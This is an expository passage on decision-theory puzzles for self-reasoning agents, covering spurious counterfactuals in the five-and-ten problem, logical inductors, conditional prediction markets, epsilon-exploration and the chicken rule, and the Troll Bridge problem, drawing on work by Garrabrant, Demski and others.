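Garrabrant regards the spurious counterfactuals of proof-based agents as another form of the same problem. In both cases, the agent accepts a claim that leads it to avoid the $10, and avoiding the $10 keeps that claim from being falsified. But the cases differ in how the agent comes to accept the claim.

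By Löb's theorem, the proof-searching agent in *Embedded Agency* always finds the spurious proof that taking the $10 is worse, provided it searches long enough. It has no initial beliefs that a designer could have set differently. An agent that uses a logical inductor can reach the same conclusion but doesn't have to. Garrabrant showed that there is an inductor with which the agent settles on the $5. If the inductor's traders start with different shares of the money, the agent may settle on the $10. The cosmic-ray agent likewise keeps taking whichever bill it took at first.

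Demski and Garrabrant make a similar distinction when they write that a spurious counterfactual may remove the feedback that would have corrected it or, with proofs, may help make itself true. Löb's theorem also makes it hard for a proof-based agent to trust a reasoner more powerful than itself, and *Understanding Trust* (2025) notes that probabilistic reasoning does avoid this problem.

The objectors are right that the Löbian derivation is specific to proof-searching agents. A probabilistic agent takes the $10 if its starting beliefs are good, but if they are bad, experience is not guaranteed to correct them. This failure is weaker than the original but much more widespread.

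### The same gap in ordinary markets

The void bets cause trouble even without an agent that reasons about itself, as in proposals for people to make decisions using conditional prediction markets, which the economist Robin Hanson calls futarchy. A company's board might open two markets on the company's share price, one where bets count only if the board fires the chief executive and one where they count only if it doesn't, and then choose the option with the higher price.

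Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) point out in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* that when somebody uses forecasts to choose an action, only the forecasts about that action can be checked, because the other actions are never taken. As a result, scoring rules that normally reward honest forecasts no longer do so in general.

Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives an example with two coins. The coin whose contracts cost more gets flipped, and its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Buyers of the other coin's contracts get their money back. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). A trader who expects others to find out which way B lands should pay more for B than for A, because if B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

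A commenter, So8res, objected that this works only while the trader's own bid doesn't decide which coin gets flipped. Anyone who pushes B into the lead without new information pays more than 60 cents for something worth 59. On this view, the prices of options that are unlikely to be chosen are unreliable, but the market may still choose well. So8res then suggested, without having thought it through, that a rich enough manipulator might still get a bad option chosen, because counterfactual bets never settle and so better-informed traders can't take the manipulator's money. This manipulator is essentially Garrabrant's rich trader, and another commenter noted the connection to Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem. Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, notes that using prices conditional on random decisions, again a form of exploration, would solve the problem.

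### Bayesian agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a detailed theory of probabilistic agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and it values an action by conditioning on taking it.

Conditioning on an action with probability zero gives 0/0, so Meulemans and colleagues assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history and action a probability above zero. Including one completely random universe among the agent's hypotheses is enough to ensure this. But that universe can then play the same role as the cosmic ray. If it is the only universe in which the agent ever takes the $10, conditioning on taking the $10 leads the agent to conclude that it is in the random universe,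 and to value the $10 at whatever such a universe pays on average.

The assumption can also fail in the long run, because an agent that learns to predict itself perfectly may give some actions a probability of exactly zero. For this case, Meulemans and colleagues take a sequence of models that each have a grain of uncertainty and that converge to the agent's own model. They define the value of an untaken action as the limit of its values in those models.

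The limit depends on the sequence. For an agent that is certain to choose the $5, one sequence has the agent take the $10 with a shrinking probability ε and get $10 when it does, so the limit is $10. In another, the agent takes the $10 with the same probability but gets nothing, so the limit is $0. Both sequences approach the same prediction, that the agent takes the $5 and receives $5. With the second sequence, taking the $5 is the best response to the agent's beliefs, and the agent never sees anything that contradicts them.

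Meulemans and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for settings in which agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring. For any environment and any fixed rules of behaviour the agents follow, there are beliefs under which every agent responds optimally and never observes anything that contradicts its beliefs. For example, an agent might be convinced that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic, and so never depart from it.

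The same result holds for agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment, which suggests that much of the problem is the ordinary difficulty of learning about actions one never tries. But self-prediction adds to it. In repeated games where players know their payoffs and see each other's moves, agents that treat themselves as separate still end up playing much as they would if their beliefs about untaken moves were correct. Meulemans and colleagues show that this equivalence does not hold for self-predicting agents. These agents can treat their own move as evidence of what similar agents will do, but they can't learn what a move would be evidence of without making it.

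Bayesian agents sometimes try an action to gain information. But an agent that expects the action to cause a catastrophe won't think the information is worth it. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that such agents need more active exploration.

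## Random exploration, and the Troll Bridge problem

An agent that never takes the $10 gets no evidence about what the $10 pays. An obvious remedy is epsilon-exploration, which makes the agent take each action with some small probability ε, whatever value it has estimated for that action. Demski and Garrabrant write that such an agent can eventually learn the consequences of its actions if it plays similar games often enough.

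The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could rule out exploring this time, it could work out which bill it will take, and the spurious reasoning would return. An agent that knows when it is exploring might also conclude that taking the $10 yields $10 on exploration rounds and nothing on ordinary ones, and no exploration round would ever contradict this.

A simple way to keep exploration unpredictable is to make the agent act against its own forecast. Garrabrant adds such a rule to the logical-inductor agent that a rich trader could keep on the $5. The agent now does the following:

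1. If the market's probability that it takes the $5 is below ε, it takes the $5.
2. If the market's probability that it takes the $10 is below ε, it takes the $10.
3. Otherwise, it takes the $5 if the market expects the $5 to pay more, and the $10 if not.

Suppose the rich trader has made the $10 look worthless. As the agent keeps taking the $5, the market's probability that it will take the $10 eventually falls below ε. The agent then takes the $10, the trader's bets on what the $10 pays take effect, and the trader loses them. This repeats until better-informed traders have enough money to set the price. Garrabrant showed that the agent ends up taking the $10 in all but about a fraction ε of rounds. With ε at 1%, it averages 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5 = $9.95 a round.

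The agent has to explore enough to ruin such a trader, however much money the trader starts with. *Density Zero Exploration*, a post that develops an idea of Garrabrant's, points out that this takes an infinite total amount of exploration. If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ on round n, the probabilities add up to only 1, and a rich enough trader can survive. With probability 1/n, they add up to infinity, even though exploration becomes ever rarer.

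### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Exploration looks like a different kind of remedy from the chicken rule. In *Troll Bridge*, a 2019 post, Demski connects them through a chain of four rules:

- **A.** If you prove that you won't take an action, take it.
- **B.** If you give an action probability zero, take it.
- **C.** If you give an action a probability below ε, take it.
- **D.** Take the action at random with probability ε.

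Rules A and B are the same for an agent that gives probability zero to exactly the statements it can disprove. Rule C extends B to small probabilities, because an agent has little experience of actions it rarely takes, and its estimates for them may be little better than undefined. Rule D differs from C only in that the unpredictability comes from an outside source, such as a coin, instead of from the agent's own probabilities, as in Garrabrant's agent.

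*Musings on Exploration* also finds an implicit exploration step in proof-based agents, because a proof that such an agent won't take an action would make it take that action.

### What exploration costs

Some actions can't be undone. Garrabrant calls it an obvious problem that an agent making many decisions might do something disastrous while exploring. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) gives the extreme case of a button that destroys the world. An agent that presses it with probability 1% per round has a 63% chance of pressing it within 100 rounds. An agent that explores less over time is still certain to press the button eventually if its exploration probabilities add up to infinity and each round's exploration is independent of the others.

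Demski would rather have an agent that tries an action only when the information seems worth the risk, but this brings back the problem of agents too pessimistic to experiment.

Random exploration can also mislead an agent even when every action is harmless, because doing something unpredictably may have different consequences from doing it regularly. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants somebody who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A theft that comes from random exploration may benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a one-off theft is worth punishing. But an agent that learned from this to steal regularly would not get the job.

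Garrabrant puts the same difficulty into the choice between the two bills. The agent receives the bill it takes, plus 100 times the probability that the market gives to its taking the $5. (Garrabrant divides the total by 1,000, which changes nothing here.) The bonus depends on the forecast for that round, and the market can't foresee exploration, so an exploring agent gets the same bonus whichever bill it takes. With ε at 1%, the payoffs are roughly these:

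| The agent's habit | Forecast that it takes the $5 | Payoff from the $5 | Payoff from the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the $5 | 99% | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| Usually takes the $10 | 1% | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

In both rows the $10 pays 5 more. An agent that usually takes the $5 discovers this when it explores, and switches to the $10. The market's prediction then shifts to the $10, and the bonus nearly disappears. The agent settles on the $10 and gets about 11 a round, whereas reliably taking the $5 would get it about 104.

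This is close to Newcomb's problem, except that the predictor knows no more than the agent does. Garrabrant expects the same failure in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to copy the agent's move. If both start out cooperating, a random defection surprises the opponent and earns a high reward, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this, and both end up defecting. *Predictable Exploration* describes the chicken rule and exploration as cutting every link through which others could predict the agent, including useful ones, such as simple reasoning that would show a partner that the agent will cooperate.

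None of this requires formal proofs. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received. They proved that in problems like Newcomb's, such an agent can settle on a policy only if every action it takes under that policy is the best one, given that it follows the policy. Always taking the $5 fails this condition in Garrabrant's example, because an agent known to take the $5 would get $5 more by taking the $10.

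So exploration gets a learning agent to take the $10 in the original problem, but it also makes the agent take the $10 when it would do better as the kind of agent that takes the $5.

### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, the chicken rule and exploration cause a new Löbian argument. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put 0, and being blown up −10. Demski credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat.

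Eisenstat's earlier version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and any other action pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so pays 10. Suppose the agent takes action 1, so that PA has proved that action 1 pays 10. From the existence of that proof and the agent's program, PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that the payoff is 10. But the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA has proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. The payoff is therefore 0. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

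This agent's refusal isn't surprising, because it acts only on proof and can't prove that its own logic is consistent. Demski finds its reason for refusing strange. The agent is certain that taking action 1 would lead to the bad outcome, as if its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent, when one would expect it to be unsure. Demski's proof-based agent, which takes whichever action has the highest payoff it can prove, refuses to cross the troll's bridge for a similar reason, even though agents of that type take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

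A probabilistic agent should find this easier, because it can weigh a small risk against a large gain. Demski's version gives probability 1 to everything PA proves and probability 0 to everything PA refutes. It follows three rules in order:

1. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
2. If its probability of not crossing is 0, it stays.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie.

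The first two rules are the chicken rule in probabilistic form. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of rule 1. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent gives X probability 1. So if it can condition on crossing at all, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
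4. It therefore didn't cross because of rule 3. Rule 2 only ever makes it stay, so it crossed because of rule 1.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. So if PA proves X, then X is true. This follows from the descriptions of the agent and the troll, so PA proves □X → X.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
8. The agent is now certain of X, values crossing at −10, and stays.

X is a spurious counterfactual. If the agent had crossed because it expected higher utility from crossing, the troll would have let it pass.

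The size of the loss makes no difference, because step 3 requires only that being blown up is worse than staying. Suppose the explosion has a utility of −0.000001 instead of −10. An agent that weighed the risk would cross if it thought the chance of crossing safely was above about one in ten million, but this agent refuses because it assigns a safe crossing probability zero.

The cosmic-ray agent and the agent misled by a rich trader would both have done well with better starting beliefs, but in Troll Bridge no starting beliefs help as long as the agent accepts what PA proves. Demski writes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that this is why the problem is serious. An agent that thought PA was probably inconsistent could reasonably refuse to cross, but this agent refuses however confident it is that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem can therefore force a bad choice on an agent that acts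 on expected payoffs, if the agent treats proofs about itself as conclusive.

### Exploring agents and logical inductors

The agent now explores with a small probability, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross, and otherwise follows the chicken rule and then expected payoffs. Demski has the troll blow up the bridge on exploration rounds too, since an agent that crosses at random isn't crossing because it is a good idea. If PA proves that crossing yields −10, the agent can cross only by exploring or by the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so crossing does yield −10, and Löb's theorem applies as before. Exploring then can't teach the agent that the bridge is safe, because every crossing it makes while exploring ends in an explosion, which agrees with the proof.

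Demski reports that a logical-inductor agent that explores also ends up refusing to cross. It might cross safely for a long time, and apparently learn that crossing is safe, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. The post leaves out the proof for this case, but Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) includes a sketch, with a warning that Demski hadn't checked it in detail.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted the sketch and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that if the market moves to 100% as soon as something is proved, a proof that crossing is bad would wipe out that trader's wealth.

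*Passing Troll Bridge*, a 2018 response, concludes that inductors of the kind Demski described probably do end up refusing to cross, and that standard ones appear able to refuse too. In a standard inductor, betting on a proved statement carries no risk, so even a small trader can bet enormous sums on it and outbid a rich one. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore make the agent stay, which is the step that Löb's theorem needs. The post describes a modified inductor that limits the size of every bet. A rich trader who favours crossing can then hold the price up despite such a proof, so it seems the agent would cross anyway and the Löbian argument would fail. However, the post leaves one step about the traders' fortunes unproved and calls the design a hack.

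The same finding affects Garrabrant's example of the rich trader and the two bills. Once somebody proves that the $10 pays $10, a small trader can bet enough on it to overwhelm the rich one, so according to the post, Garrabrant's argument that some inductors settle on the $5 doesn't work. But the post's author strongly suspects that the order in which proofs appear could lead any logical inductor to take either bill. If so, logical inductors have much the same problem with search order as proof-searching agents.

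Demski describes the modified inductor as reasoning logically "with some looseness", and finds this unsatisfying. A market that doesn't fully believe what has been proved leaves free money for its traders. That is a good reason to make it less loose, but doing so makes the agent's decisions worse. It is hard to justify allowing looseness only where it happens to help.

Another objection, from a commenter under *Troll Bridge*, concerns agents with limited time. If "provable" means provable in PA, an agent that hasn't yet found the proof may still expect crossing to be worthwhile and cross for a good reason, so the step from "X is provable" to "X is true" fails. If "provable" means that the agent's own search finds a proof, that step works, but Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a search that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski accepted the second reading and pointed to Critch's version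 of the theorem for proofs of limited length, but added that this takes further assumptions because a limited search may not find the right proof. The argument is complete for an agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs, but it remains a plausible sketch for more realistic agents.

### Is the agent making a mistake?

Some readers thought that the proof-based agent was reasoning well. In one reader's paraphrase, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved that it's consistent, so it's inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this isn't obviously pathological, but compared it to a mistake in chess. Suppose moving your queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. You reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. You conclude that you would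 bungle it too, so you don't make the move.

The commenter defended even this, arguing that a player whose skill varies from day to day may be right to take a bad-looking move as a sign of more bad moves to come. Demski agreed for cases where the player has some independent reason to think the move is bad. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad because of the mistakes that would follow it, and the player expects those mistakes only because the move looks bad.

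Demski also allowed that the proof-based agent might have an independent reason not to cross, since it can never prove that crossing is safe and so would never knowingly take the risk. The probabilistic agent lacks that reason because it can take calculated risks, and the Löbian argument is its only reason to think crossing is dumb.

Another commenter argued that an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because the agent would cross only if something had gone wrong with its reasoning. The agent, however, is still deciding, and should ask only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed, and this seems the most convincing account of the mistake. But to follow that advice, the agent needs a way to work out what its action would cause without relying on what the action would be evidence of.

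The troll is contrived. Stuart Armstrong objected that the proof-based argument depends on what the agent does by default, and fails if the default is to cross. Demski answered by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory call the problem unfair, because they think it makes sense for the agent to act as if it controlled whether PA is consistent. Demski doesn't claim that such situations are common, but uses them to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently, and a theory can fail that test even if the situation never occurs.

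The problem also doesn't apply to every agent that explores. An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't reason about its own code, and Demski concedes that it is not a true example. If the troll punishes its exploration, it may never learn to cross. But if it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses on rounds when it isn't exploring, gets 10 each time, and keeps crossing. A harsher troll could also punish any crossing that lacks a history of safe crossings. No agent could build up that history, so every learner would fail, though not because of bad reasoning. Demski compares this to not putting your hand in a fire that has burned you every time.

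For agents that do reason about themselves, Demski describes a catch-22. Without the chicken rule or something like it, they can fall for spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. With the rule, they can cross for a reason unrelated to whether crossing is good, and the troll can punish that. In 2021, Demski proposed giving the agent a separate estimate of what each action would cause, learned from experience, that a proof cannot override. This estimate should match the ordinary conditional expectation in situations that actually arise, but the two could differ under a supposition such as "suppose PA proves X". The agent would cross even under that supposition, so step 4 of the argument would fail and PA would never prove X. Demski had not worked out a concrete version of such an agent.
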